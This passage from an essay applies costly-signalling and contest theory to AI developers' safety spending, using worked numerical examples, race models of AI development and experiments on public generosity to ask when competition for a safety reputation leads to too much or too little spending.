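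The potlatch meets the remaining conditions well. Guests counted the property, and a host gained something of lasting value if they then recognised his title. The contests of destruction also fit, because nobody could fake the loss of a copper sunk in the sea. A large potlatch was therefore fairly good evidence of wealth, credit and a loyal following. These qualities mattered in a chief because his rivals needed to know whether he could match them and his lenders needed to know whether he could repay.

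### A gift and a test

People who judge an AI developer mostly want to know whether it is careful. Suppose that a good name is worth 10 units to any developer, and that the public gives one to any developer that makes a large enough gift to safety. A gift costs a careful developer and a careless one the same. If the public requires a gift of 6, both give it and each gains 4. If it requires 12, neither gives. Both give at any requirement below 10 and neither gives at any above it, so the gifts don't show the public which developer is careful.

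The same gift can distinguish rich developers from poor ones. Suppose each dollar matters three times as much to a poor developer as to a rich one, perhaps because the poor developer would have to dismiss engineers to raise the money. The poor developer won't give more than about 3.3, because three times any larger amount is more than the good name is worth. A rich developer will give up to 10, so any gift between 3.4 and 10 proves that the giver is rich.

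Now suppose the public instead gives a good name to developers that pass a difficult safety test. Outside experts might spend a month trying to make a model help with a biological weapon. A careful developer has already fixed most of the weaknesses they would look for, so passing costs it only 2, mainly in staff time. A careless developer would first have to do years of neglected work, which would cost 12. The careful developer takes the test and gains 8. The careless one declines because it would lose 2.

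The table combines both differences, for a required gift of 5 and with every cost tripled for poor developers.

| Developer | Net gain from the gift | Net gain from the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rich and careful | 5 | 8 |
| Rich and careless | 5 | −2 |
| Poor and careful | −5 | 4 |
| Poor and careless | −5 | −26 |

Both rich developers make the gift, and both careful developers take the test. A public that relied on gifts would admire the rich, careless developer and overlook the poor, careful one. It would make such mistakes more often if careful developers tended to be poorer because they had spent their money on safety work that nobody saw.

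A gift can prove that a developer cares about preventing harm if it costs more than the resulting good name is worth to that developer, because a developer who wanted only the good name would not make it. Suppose two equally rich developers each value a good name at 10. The careful one also values the harm prevention at 4, while the careless one does not value it at all. The careful developer would give up to 14 and the careless one would stop at 10, so a gift of 12 would show which one is careful. But the public would need to know what a good name is worth to each developer. Otherwise, it might see a sacrifice in a gift that was worth making for the good name alone.

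### Must an honest signal be wasteful?

Zahavi drew a stronger conclusion from his theory than this arithmetic supports. He held that waste itself makes signals reliable, and he proposed that signals evolve through a special process that favours waste over efficiency. If he was right, a developer could earn trust only by wasting resources.

Penn and Számadó reject this completely. They find Zahavi's reasoning circular because he explained the cost of signals by their reliability and their reliability by their cost. They also repeat the biologist Richard Dawkins's joke that, on Zahavi's logic, evolution should favour males with one leg and one eye. But they mainly dispute the belief that Grafen's model proved Zahavi right. In that model, each male puts into his display whatever amount best serves his own reproduction, which makes it an efficient investment rather than waste. Weak males stay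 honest because exaggerating would do them more harm than good, regardless of what honest males spend.

A signal can be reliable even if it is free to an honest sender. Penn and Számadó describe a model by Magnus Enquist in which two animals compete for something, and each can claim to be strong for free. A weak animal that claims to be strong will scare off other weak animals, but sooner or later it will have to fight a strong one. If that fight is dangerous enough, weak animals tell the truth. Similarly, the safety test would still separate careful developers from careless ones if passing it cost a careful developer nothing, as long as a careless one still faced a cost of 12.

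One reply is that costly-signalling theory does not require waste. Smith and Bliege Bird correctly state the condition as a higher cost or a lower benefit for those who lack the quality, and their explanation of turtle hunting does not require Zahavi's special process. They go too far, though, when they list a significant cost among the theory's key conditions. Rosenstock offers another partial defence, arguing that "costly" and "hard to fake" are two ways of looking at the same thing. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator uses energy, but we could just as well say that a slow gazelle cannot leap like that. This makes part of the dispute a matter of words, but it does not support the claim that honest senders must waste something.

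Later models have taken the criticism further. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023) presents a general model in which honest signals can be free or even benefit the sender. Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, keep the link between expense and quality but drop the idea of a handicap. In their model, an animal's reproductive success depends on survival multiplied by mating, so it does badly if it neglects either. In a simplified version, an animal with 10 units of energy does best by putting 5 into each, and an animal with 6 units does best by putting 3 into each. The stronger animal has the larger display because it has more energy for both. On this account, an expensive display reveals how much energy the animal has in total, much as a gift reveals the giver's wealth.

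Signals may also be only partly honest. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated the evolution of signalling and found that it was far more likely to end in partial honesty than in handicaps. To see how partial honesty can be stable, suppose a safety pledge costs a careful developer 2 and a careless one 4, and a good name is still worth 10. If the public believed every pledge, every careless developer would make one. But if the public believes a pledge only 40 percent of the time, the expected gain from pledging is 4. Careless developers then break even, so some will pledge and others won't, while careful developers come out ahead and always pledge. A pledge therefore makes it more likely, but far from certain, that the developer is careful. Much of what developers announce is probably evidence of this weaker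 kind.

### Costly signals from AI developers

In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI in a report called *Decoding Intentions*. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. It describes four mechanisms:

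- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test AI models.
- **Sunk costs** are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall in the future, as when a developer agrees to continuing verification of its systems or to accounting for how it uses its chips.
- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender can offset them later through its own actions. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand better.

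Some of these mechanisms show care better than others. A testing facility costs the same whether or not the developer later acts on the results, so the building alone proves little more than a gift would. A public promise is better evidence if breaking it would hurt the developer, which depends on whether anyone would notice and object. Continuing verification gives a careless developer repeated chances to fail. Reducible costs are also quite strong evidence, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose tools for understanding a model cost 12, and a developer that really uses them saves 10 by catching faults early. The tools then cost a careful developer a net 2, while a developer that bought them for show bears the full 12, exactly as in the safety test.

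CSET's best-known example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude. According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in 2026 that the company had an early version in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said Anthropic did not release it because the company feared that doing so would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Claude came out in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started a rush of competing products. *Decoding Intentions* classed the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible future revenue, and argued that the delay made the company's commitment to safety more credible.

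The judgement caused trouble at OpenAI because Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, sat on OpenAI's board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* reports that the criticism of ChatGPT's release led to a confrontation between Toner and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shortly before the board briefly dismissed him. Evidently at least one developer thought such comparisons mattered.

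Anthropic's delay is some evidence of real concern about a race, because waiting offered little to a developer that wanted only a good name. Anthropic was not widely known in 2022, and the public could hardly admire it for withholding a product that few people had heard of. A developer that feared a race had another reason to wait. The delay therefore somewhat resembles the gift of 12, which makes sense only for a giver who cares about the result. The lost revenue alone cannot distinguish a careful developer from a careless one, because it would have hurt both equally.

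This argument has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic may not have known what it was giving up. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports Amodei's view that the decision lost the company the lead in consumer AI. But ChatGPT's success surprised almost everyone, and a sacrifice is evidence of motive only to the extent that the person making it expects the loss. Second, outsiders depend largely on Anthropic's own account of its reasons. A company might also delay a chatbot because the product is unfinished or because it lacks the computing power to serve millions of users. The delay is evidence of care, but weaker evidence than the size of the eventual loss suggests.

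The same act can also cost a developer less as it grows famous. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking abilities and instead gave access to selected technology partners, according to *The Deferral Trap*, published by CPPPE, a policy centre at the University of Maryland. In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026), a technology insider dismisses the company's warnings as hype meant to help it corner the market. Even if the critic is wrong about the motive, a careless developer with an impressive model would make the same announcement if calling a model too dangerous to release makes customers want it more.

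### How signals lose their meaning

Rosenstock uses the term "beneficence signaling" for all the ways AI developers can express that their technology, and the way they develop it, are good for society, a much broader category than CSET's costly signals. Rosenstock also separates the intent behind a signal from its value as evidence. The employees who write a company's ethical principles may be sincere, but if nothing in the company's incentives makes it follow those principles, outsiders can learn almost nothing from them about what the company will do.

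Developers can mislead people without lying, for instance by publishing a good score on one measure and omitting a poor score on a related one. They might also "launder" signals, as Rosenstock puts it, through universities or governments. People tend to assume that scientific papers exist to share knowledge, so they may be less sceptical of a company's safety claims in a paper than in an advertisement.

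Even a good signal can become unreliable. Rosenstock applies Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If people reward a signal and someone finds a way to send it without having the quality it is supposed to show, others will imitate them until the signal means little. In Rosenstock's example, a decent student essay used to be fair evidence that the student had learned the material, because it was difficult to write one otherwise. ChatGPT made it easy, and professors lost faith in essays even though the essays looked the same.

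A safety test could fail in the same way. Suppose careless developers find out which questions the testers usually ask and train their models to handle only those, so that passing costs them 8 instead of 12. If a good name is worth 10, they now gain 2 by passing, and a pass no longer shows that a developer is careful. Keeping the questions secret would help, but the test can also fail without any cheating. If customers and regulators came to admire a pass so much that a good name was worth 13, a careless developer would pay the full 12 to pass, but would at least have done the neglected safety work. If they came to admire gifts that much instead, developers would be willing to give up to 13 rather than 10, and the public would still not know which of them were careful.

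## When does competition for status make everyone spend too much?

In the examples so far, the public could think well of every developer that made a large enough gift or passed the test, so one developer's good reputation didn't harm another's. Status is often scarcer. Only one chief could hold a disputed fishing site, and only one developer can have the best reputation for safety. If people judge developers by comparing them, each has a reason to spend more when its rivals do, and they may all spend heavily just to keep the same rank.

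Economists call competition for status a contest, meaning that rivals spend to win a prize and the losers do not get their spending back. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* lists examples from marketing, litigation, elections, sport and war. Contest theory predicts how much the rivals will spend, but whether that is too much for society also depends on what the money achieves and what else the rivals are competing for.

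### Four developers and a prize of $8 billion

The best-known model comes from Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied how much companies waste on lobbying for privileges such as monopolies. In its simplest form, a rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a company that pays for a quarter of the lobbying has a one-in-four chance of getting the monopoly. Corchón notes in *The theory of contests* that the share can also be the fraction of the prize a rival receives. This second reading suits reputation better, because people can admire several developers to different degrees.

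Suppose four developers compete for admiration worth $8 billion in total, through extra customers, better recruits and friendlier regulators. Three of them each spend $1.5 billion on visible safety. The fourth then faces these choices:

| Fourth developer's spending ($bn) | Share of the admiration | Value of that share ($bn) | Net gain ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 18% | 1.45 | 0.45 |
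| 1.5 | 25% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 31% | 2.46 | 0.46 |
| 3.0 | 40% | 3.20 | 0.20 |

Its best choice is also $1.5 billion, so none of the four has a reason to change.

The general result takes three steps. Call the prize V, one developer's spending x and its rivals' combined spending R.

1. The developer's net gain is V × x / (x + R) − x.
2. One more dollar brings it V × R / (x + R)² of extra admiration. It keeps spending until this falls to one dollar.
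3. If all n developers spend the same amount, R is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Putting these into step 2 gives x = V(n − 1)/n².

Together, n developers competing for a prize worth V spend V(n − 1)/n. Four developers competing for $8 billion would spend $6 billion in total, or $1.5 billion each. Two developers would spend more each, $2 billion, but only $4 billion in total. Ten would spend $720 million each and $7.2 billion in total.

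Each of the four developers receives admiration worth $2 billion, for a net gain of $500 million after what it spends. If they all agreed to spend only $100 million, they would still divide the admiration equally, and each would gain $1.9 billion. But a developer that broke the agreement and spent $1.25 billion would attract about 81 percent of the admiration and gain $5.2 billion. An agreement to spend less would therefore need a way to punish any developer that broke it.

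Corchón's version of the formula has two further terms. One measures how strongly the audience responds to differences in spending. If it responds half as strongly, developers spend half as much. The other is the developer's net cost per dollar spent. If developers recover 40 cents of every dollar they spend on safety because the work also improves their products, the four would spend $10 billion, more than the whole prize, but their net cost would still be $6 billion. A safety budget that looks extravagant compared with the value of a good reputation may therefore be partly ordinary spending on the product.

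The order in which developers commit also matters. They can announce pledges one after another, each having read the earlier ones. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that when rivals move in turn, just a few of them will together spend almost as much as the prize is worth, though the order makes no difference when there are only two.

Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, argue that rivals would spend more than the prize is worth only because of emotion or some other departure from rationality. Overconfidence could be one such departure. Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, shows that rivals who overestimate the effect of their own efforts can together spend more than the prize is worth, although extreme overconfidence makes them spend less. A developer that overestimates how much the public will like its new safety institute could plausibly make this mistake.

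Tullock himself thought that people spent much less on lobbying than the privileges were worth. One of his explanations, according to Hillman and Long, is that groups often seek benefits that all their members will share, so each member leaves the effort to the others. This could easily happen with AI safety, where developers can compete for status only if their audience can tell them apart. If the public thinks AI companies are all alike, one developer's generosity improves the whole industry's reputation, and its rivals benefit without paying.

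### When the largest spender takes everything

Sometimes the audience notices only the winner. Economists model this as an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder takes the whole prize and everyone pays what they bid. Potlatches in which two chiefs claimed the same position came close to this.

No fixed level of spending is stable in an all-pay auction. If three developers spend $2 billion each, the fourth can win all the admiration, worth $8 billion, by spending slightly more. The others would then want to outspend it, which pushes the bids up. As the bids approach $8 billion, the winner gains almost nothing and a loser is out almost $8 billion, so a developer would do better to drop out. But if all of them dropped out, any one of them could win with a tiny bid.

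The only stable outcome is for developers to spend unpredictably. If the four behave alike, each spends $2 billion on average, so the total averages $8 billion, the full value of the prize. Each developer spends less than $1 billion half the time and occasionally spends almost $8 billion. As Dickson notes, the total can exceed the prize in a particular round, but not on average.

Rivals spend considerably less in this contest when they are unequal. Suppose two developers compete and both value the prize at $8 billion. Together they spend $8 billion on average. If one of them values it at only $4 billion, it will never bid more than that, and the other can win for certain by bidding slightly above $4 billion. The weaker developer often bids nothing, the stronger one bids less than it would against an equal, and their average total falls to $3 billion. We should therefore expect closely matched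 developers to make the most lavish displays.

Contest organisers may prefer to give the whole prize to one winner. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) models several organisers who compete to attract as much effort as possible. In one stable outcome, they all choose a winner-take-all all-pay auction, in which the contestant who puts in the most effort wins the whole prize and the others get nothing for their effort. A publisher that wanted developers to spend as much as possible on safety might similarly name a single winner instead of giving grades. That would raise visible spending, but not necessarily safety.

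### Rank and the things other people see

In 1985 the American economist Robert Frank argued that people overspend on things that others can see and compare, and underspend on things that others cannot. Workplace safety was one of his examples. A worker may take a dangerous job because the higher pay buys a house near a better school. If all workers do this, they bid up the price of those houses, so nobody gets ahead and everyone runs more risk. AI developers, unlike these workers, can show off part of their safety work, so Frank's argument predicts that they will spend too much on the visible part and too little on the rest.

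Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, model this kind of rivalry. In their model, people care about their rank in spending on one status good, and everyone spends an inefficiently large amount on it. To see why, suppose four developers spend $1 billion, $2 billion, $3 billion and $4 billion on visible safety. If they all halved their spending, the ranking would stay the same and they would save $5 billion in total. But a developer that halved its spending alone could drop a place.

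Hopkins and Kornienko also find that in a richer society almost everyone spends more on the status good, and people at any given income are worse off. So if investors put more money into AI, visible safety spending could rise sharply even if no developer had become more worried about safety. Hopkins adds in *Cardinal Sins* that when people simply want to outdo one another, a suitable change in what everyone spends would make them all better off, so developers might welcome a joint limit on visible safety spending.

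Such a limit would not necessarily benefit the public. In these models, the status good, like an expensive watch, benefits only its buyer. But safety spending may protect people outside the rivalry.

### Adding the benefit to everyone else

According to Corchón, a planner concerned with society's welfare would stop contests that produce nothing useful but might subsidise those that produce something valuable, such as research. Competition over visible safety could be either kind.

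Suppose each dollar of visible safety work prevents 50 cents of harm. The four developers' $6 billion then prevents $3 billion of harm, and society has wasted the other $3 billion. If each dollar prevents $2 of harm, the same spending prevents $12 billion, and the contest has corrected part of the shortfall that we would expect from developers that ignore harm to strangers. Spending would still be too low, because another dollar would prevent another $2. The $8 billion of admiration doesn't count as a benefit to society in either case, since one developer's larger share is another's smaller one. (It could count if admiration directed customers to developers that really were more careful, but this requires a signal that careless developers would not send.)

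In practice, the first dollars would probably do more good than later ones. Suppose the first dollar prevents $3 of harm, and this falls by 50 cents with every billion spent. The ideal level of spending is then $4 billion, where the next dollar prevents $1 of harm. The contest raises spending to $6 billion, and the last $2 billion prevents only $1 billion of harm. This is still much better than spending nothing, because the full $6 billion prevents $9 billion of harm, a net benefit of $3 billion, compared with $4 billion at the ideal level. A smaller prize, worth about $5.3 billion, would have produced the ideal amount of spending.

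Research on charity supports this more favourable view of rivalry. In 1996 the economists Amihai Glazer and Kai Konrad proposed that people give to charity partly to show that they are rich. A former student whose gift appears in the alumni magazine can impress distant classmates who would never see the donor's car. Glazer and Konrad pointed out that donors rarely give anonymously, which is hard to explain if they care only about the cause. The desire for prestige is useful because it gives donors a reason not to wait for someone else to pay.

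The economist William Harbaugh showed in 1998 that when charities publish gifts by size bracket, donors who want prestige have a reason to give the smallest amount that gets them into a bracket. Suppose newspapers report only whether a developer's safety pledge reaches $1 billion. A developer that would have pledged $800 million might add $200 million to reach the threshold, while one that would have pledged $1.3 billion could pledge $300 million less without losing prestige. If both did so, the total would fall by $100 million. A threshold can therefore limit competitive giving as well as encourage it. Guests' expectations may have set a similar limit for a new chief, whose gifts only had to match them.

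In both of these charity models, the money may not go where it does the most good. A donor who wants to look rich gets the same prestige from a useless hospital wing as from a useful one if the plaques are equally large.

### What happens to the work that nobody sees

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs that consist of several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on curiosity or clear thinking. They will do this even if they aren't lazy or cynical, because time spent on anything else reduces their bonus. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat salary can work better than a bonus, even though it rewards no task in particular.

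Public admiration gives developers an extra reason to fund visible safety work. Suppose a developer moves $1 billion of a fixed safety budget from unseen work that prevents $3 of harm per dollar to visible work that prevents 50 cents. The $1 billion now prevents $500 million of harm instead of $3 billion, a loss of $2.5 billion, but the published safety budget doesn't change. To make up the loss with new money, the developer would have to spend another $5 billion on visible work.

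Even a small diversion can cancel the benefit of the contest. If visible work prevents 50 cents of harm per dollar, the four developers' $6 billion prevents $3 billion of harm. If $1 billion of that money was diverted from unseen work that prevents $3 of harm per dollar, the contest would provide no extra protection. If visible work prevented $2 of harm per dollar, $4 billion of the $6 billion could come from unseen work before the contest became harmful on balance.

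How much developers divert depends on which resources are scarce. A developer with plenty of cash can pay for a public fund without cancelling any internal testing. A small team of experienced safety researchers is harder to expand quickly, and if its members spend a month on a paper for publication, they lose that time for finding flaws in the next model.

Visible and unseen work can also support each other. If a developer needs thorough internal testing to pass a public audit, admiration for passing makes the testing more valuable. The multitask argument is therefore strongest against displays that a developer can produce without doing the unseen work.

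### The race to be first

So far the developers have competed only to look safe, but they also compete to build the most capable AI, and safety work can slow them down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with one winner. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its s is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. The teams also have some enmity e towards one another. When e is 0, a team does not mind if a rival succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

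Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount improves its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = μ/(e × n). If this value exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

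With four teams, maximum enmity and μ (how much capability matters) at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. Halving either the number of teams or the enmity lowers that chance to 50 percent. Raising μ to 3 instead lowers it from 75 to 25 percent, because a team gains less by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues do not include status, but we can add it. Suppose the public rewards every team for its safety whether or not it wins, and that complete safety would earn status worth a quarter as much as a successful AI. A team that cuts safety then loses some status. With four teams, maximum enmity and μ at 1, the equilibrium safety level, s, rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 50 percent. The status reward reduces a dangerous shortage of safety here and is far from causing an excess. It works only because the public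 can see s. If developers instead compete by paying into safety funds that leave s unchanged, the risk remains 75 percent however large the funds are.

Developers can also respond to better safety by racing faster. In Gan's model, developers that must use 25 percent of their computing power for safety research put all the rest into capability research, raising its share from 50 to 75 percent. If safety research instead becomes 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the developers' old speed, but they speed up and it falls only to 66 percent. Gan's developers ignore what they earn from customers during the race, so the model probably exaggerates how readily they would take computing power away from customers. The direction of the effect is still plausible, since a developer that feels safer has less reason to go slowly.

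*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence about who cuts corners. Players' choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponent did. These findings came from exploratory analysis of a short, simplified race without reputational concerns. They suggest, but do not directly test, that admiration for safety may influence developers least when they have fallen behind.

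### When a race can be too safe

Not every race model implies that developers need more safety. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, describe developers that can either take precautions or skip them and go faster. A developer that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. If skipping precautions makes development one and a half times as fast, there are three ranges of risk:

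- **Below 33 percent:** developers skip precautions, and this gives them the best joint result because the extra speed is worth the risk.
- **Between 33 and 78 percent:** developers would do better jointly if they all took precautions, but competition leads them to skip them.
- **Above 78 percent:** developers take precautions without any outside pressure.

Status pressure would be useful in the middle range. In the lowest range it could make developers too cautious, and Han and colleagues find that punishing every developer that takes risks does this. They propose letting developers choose whether to promise safety, and punishing only those that break the promise. Developers then behave more safely in the middle range without giving up useful risks in the lowest one. If punishment is weak or expensive to carry out, some developers promise safety and cheat. Han and colleagues suggest damaging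 the public reputation of those that cheat, so taking status away from developers that break promises might work better than awarding it to those that make generous ones.

The risk level below which this model treats safety as excessive is much too high for catastrophes, so its lowest risk range fits buggy products much better than dangerous ones. *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced the underlying race, specifies that the risk falls only on the unsafe player. It may be reasonable to accept a 30 percent chance of losing one's own investment, but not a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills strangers. Counting the strangers' losses makes precautions worthwhile at far lower levels of risk.

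### Admiring developers for raising the alarm

A developer can also gain status by warning that AI is dangerous, but rivals may not believe the warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two developers that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Both fear falling behind, so they act only if they think the risk is very high, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. A developer that discloses selectively to make the danger look worse can undermine trust in shared evidence. Warnings are most credible when the rival could almost verify them itself.

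Rivals may also learn something they want to know. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model has probably built an advanced model. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a developer whose warning helps outsiders defend themselves but may prompt a competitor to speed up. Without any outside reward, the developer warns only when it expects the protection to outweigh the extra danger from the competitor, so warnings make an accident less likely. Publicity, subsidies or other rewards weaken this safeguard, because the developer may now warn for the sake of the reward. Ding's numerical example shows the effect:

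| Outside reward for a warning (in the model's units) | Chance that a warning makes the rival speed up | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

A moderate reward nearly doubles the benefit because developers issue warnings they would otherwise have withheld. A large reward makes the public less safe than if nobody could issue warnings. Ding proposes also letting developers warn defenders confidentially. At a reward of 3.25, this makes the reduction in risk more than six times as large, even though confidential warnings reach fewer defenders. The numbers are invented and the changes in risk are tiny, but the example shows that an audience can admire a useful act too much, and that less visible safety work is sometimes better.

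### What decides whether spending is too high or too low

Corchón's formula can cover both the race and the competition for status, because it allows a dollar of spending to cost a developer more or less than a dollar. If spending a dollar on safety also loses a developer $2 of expected winnings in the race, that dollar costs $3, and the four developers spend $2 billion in total, a third of what they would spend without the race. The lost winnings need not count as a cost to society, because rivals gain them.

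The table changes one assumption at a time from a starting case. In that case, the first dollar spent on visible work prevents $3 of harm and each further dollar prevents steadily less, so the best total for society is $4 billion.

| Assumption | Developers spend ($bn) | Society would want ($bn) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four developers, a prize of $8 billion, no loss in the race | 6 | 4 | Too high |
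| The largest spender takes the whole prize | 8 on average | 4 | Too high |
| Only two developers compete | 4 | 4 | About right |
| A good reputation is worth half as much | 3 | 4 | Too low |
| The audience responds half as strongly to spending | 3 | 4 | Too low |
| Each safety dollar also costs $2 in the race | 2 | 4 | Too low |
| Effectiveness falls by 20 cents per billion, not 50 | 6 | 10 | Too low |

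These totals cover only visible work. Even a total that looks about right could leave the public worse off if developers took the money from more effective work that nobody sees.

The cost in the race is probably the most important of these assumptions, because the prize for leading in AI could be far larger than the prize for looking responsible. In the table's first case, developers spend too little once a safety dollar costs them more than an extra 50 cents in the race. This cost also varies by type of safety work. A cash grant to university researchers barely slows a wealthy developer, but holding back a finished model for two months could let a rival take the lead. Even if the public admired a dollar of each equally, developers competing for status would tend to make too many grants and accept too little delay.

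## Do people reward what a good deed costs or what it achieves?

The contest models assumed that audiences admire a developer more when it spends more on visible safety. Real audiences might admire results regardless of spending, or admire spending only up to some respectable level. They might also resent a company that obviously wants to be admired. Psychologists have tested these possibilities, mostly with small gifts of money between strangers, and economists have looked for similar patterns among car buyers and large companies.

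An audience can make people give more, or make them give to things that do less good. It can also make them talk more about what they would have done anyway, which changes what outsiders believe without changing what they spend.

### Giving while others watch

Hardy and Van Vugt (2006), in *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas*, split 66 students into groups of three and gave each student 100 pence to keep or to put into a group fund. They doubled the fund and divided it equally, so students lost a third of every penny they put in. In half the groups, students then learned what each member had given before they played again. The average gift rose from 59 to 68 pence in these groups and stayed at about 57 in the others.

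The most generous students earned less than the others, 146 pence against 166, but they gained status. Groups chose their largest giver as leader 82 percent of the time when gifts were public, but only 36 percent of the time when gifts were private, which is about what chance would produce. In a second experiment, 150 students, again in groups of three, took money from a shared pot. The student who took the least in each group was rated 5.2 out of 7 for status on average, and the one who took the most was rated 3.9.

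An audience clearly increased spending in these games, though only the ten highest earners in each experiment received real money. But we cannot tell from the games whether the students admired sacrifice or results, because the experimenters doubled every gift, so the student who gave up the most also did the most for the group.

Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, tested whether people give even more when they must compete for a partner. Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024), in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, summarise the design. Two adults could each donate up to $10, which the experimenters doubled and split equally between them. A third person then played the same game with one of the two. The adults gave more when the third person could see their gifts and choose a partner than when the experimenters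 matched partners at random. The third person also tended to choose the more generous adult. A later study with a similar design found the same effect of partner choice in eight-year-olds, but not in five-year-olds.

If people give more simply because someone is watching, a developer with ten rivals would behave much like one with none, but if they give more to be chosen over someone else, extra rivals could push spending up. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022) tested this again with 2,253 people online in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*. Participants who learned that one stranger had shared 50 cents unfairly with another could spend up to 45 cents of their own money to compensate the victim. They spent more when a future partner would find out, but the chance to be chosen by that partner had no clear additional effect.

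This makes the earlier result less certain but doesn't overturn it. The two games differed, the stakes were tiny, and only about half of the participants who made these choices understood all the rules. Batistoni and colleagues did find that people preferred partners who had spent more on helping. They were right to, because those who spent more later returned more of the money a partner entrusted to them.

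Rivals can raise their offers over time without giving more in total than they would have without competition. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues let two chimpanzees offer grapes to a third, which could accept only one offer. The chimpanzees were more likely to raise their offers during a session when they had a rival than when they did not. But they started lower, with about 2.3 grapes instead of 3.5, and offered no more overall. Similarly, a series of growing safety pledges might have begun with an unusually small one.

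### Competition between real donors

In 2015 Nichola Raihani and Sarah Smith looked for competitive giving on online fundraising pages. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues report that men in the study competed with other men's donations when the fundraiser was an attractive woman, but not when it was a man or a less attractive woman. The competition raised more money for a real cause, but it evidently depended on who was watching. A developer might likewise try to outdo a rival's pledge in front of engineers it hopes to recruit and ignore the same pledge elsewhere.

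Other donors mostly seem to follow the crowd. Sisco and Weber (2019), in *Examining charitable giving in real-world online donations*, analysed more than $44 million of gifts on the fundraising website GoFundMe. The average of the gifts visible on the page influenced how much people gave, and influenced men more than women. This differs from competing, because a donor who follows the average will give less when the visible gifts are small.

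Some donors avoid the competition. In Sisco and Weber's data, 21 percent of donations were anonymous to the public. *Hidden altruism in a real-world setting* (Raihani 2014) found that donors on another fundraising website were especially likely to hide their names when they gave very little or a great deal. Raihani suggests that the largest donors may fear resentment, since groups sometimes punish or exclude their most generous members. An industry might do the same to a developer whose safety spending made everyone else look bad.

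### Gifts that achieve nothing

To separate sacrifice from results, an experimenter has to hold one fixed. Charlotte Hardy did this in an experiment reported in the doctoral thesis *Nice Guys Finish First* (2007). In it, 37 students watched what they believed were four other people playing the group-fund game. Two players had £10 and two had £5. In each pair, one player gave £5 and the other gave £1.

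The player who gave all of his £5 received a status score of 8.1, while the player who gave £5 out of £10 received 6.0. Their gifts did the same amount of good, so the difference must have been a reward for sacrifice. When the students later divided £5 with one of the players, they gave the poorer donor £2.13 on average and the richer one £1.52. The two players who gave only £1 received much less.

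These students knew exactly what each player could afford, but people who read about a $100 million safety fund rarely know what the developer gave up for it. They may therefore admire a rich company for a gift that is small relative to its wealth. Experts who study the company's accounts could correct for this, but they would still be rewarding the company for its sacrifice rather than for what the fund achieved.

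In *Cooperation through competition*, Van Vugt and Hardy (2009) went further by making some gifts useless. Students in groups of three had £1 each, and every member would receive a £1.50 bonus if the group's gifts reached a target. In one experiment, with 86 students, some learned that the other two members had already reached the target. In another, with 72 students, some groups faced a target of £3.50, although they had only £3 between them.

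| What a gift could achieve | Average gift if anonymous (pence) | Average gift if public (pence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment: help reach the target | 62 | 69 |
| First experiment: nothing, because others had reached it | 21 | 53 |
| Second experiment: help reach the target | 60 | 64 |
| Second experiment: nothing, because it was out of reach | 13 | 45 |

Publicity had a large effect on giving when the gift was useless, but little effect when it could help, because most students then already had a good reason to give. In the second experiment, the largest giver in a public group also received more status when the group could not reach its target (5.4 out of 7) than when it could (4.5).

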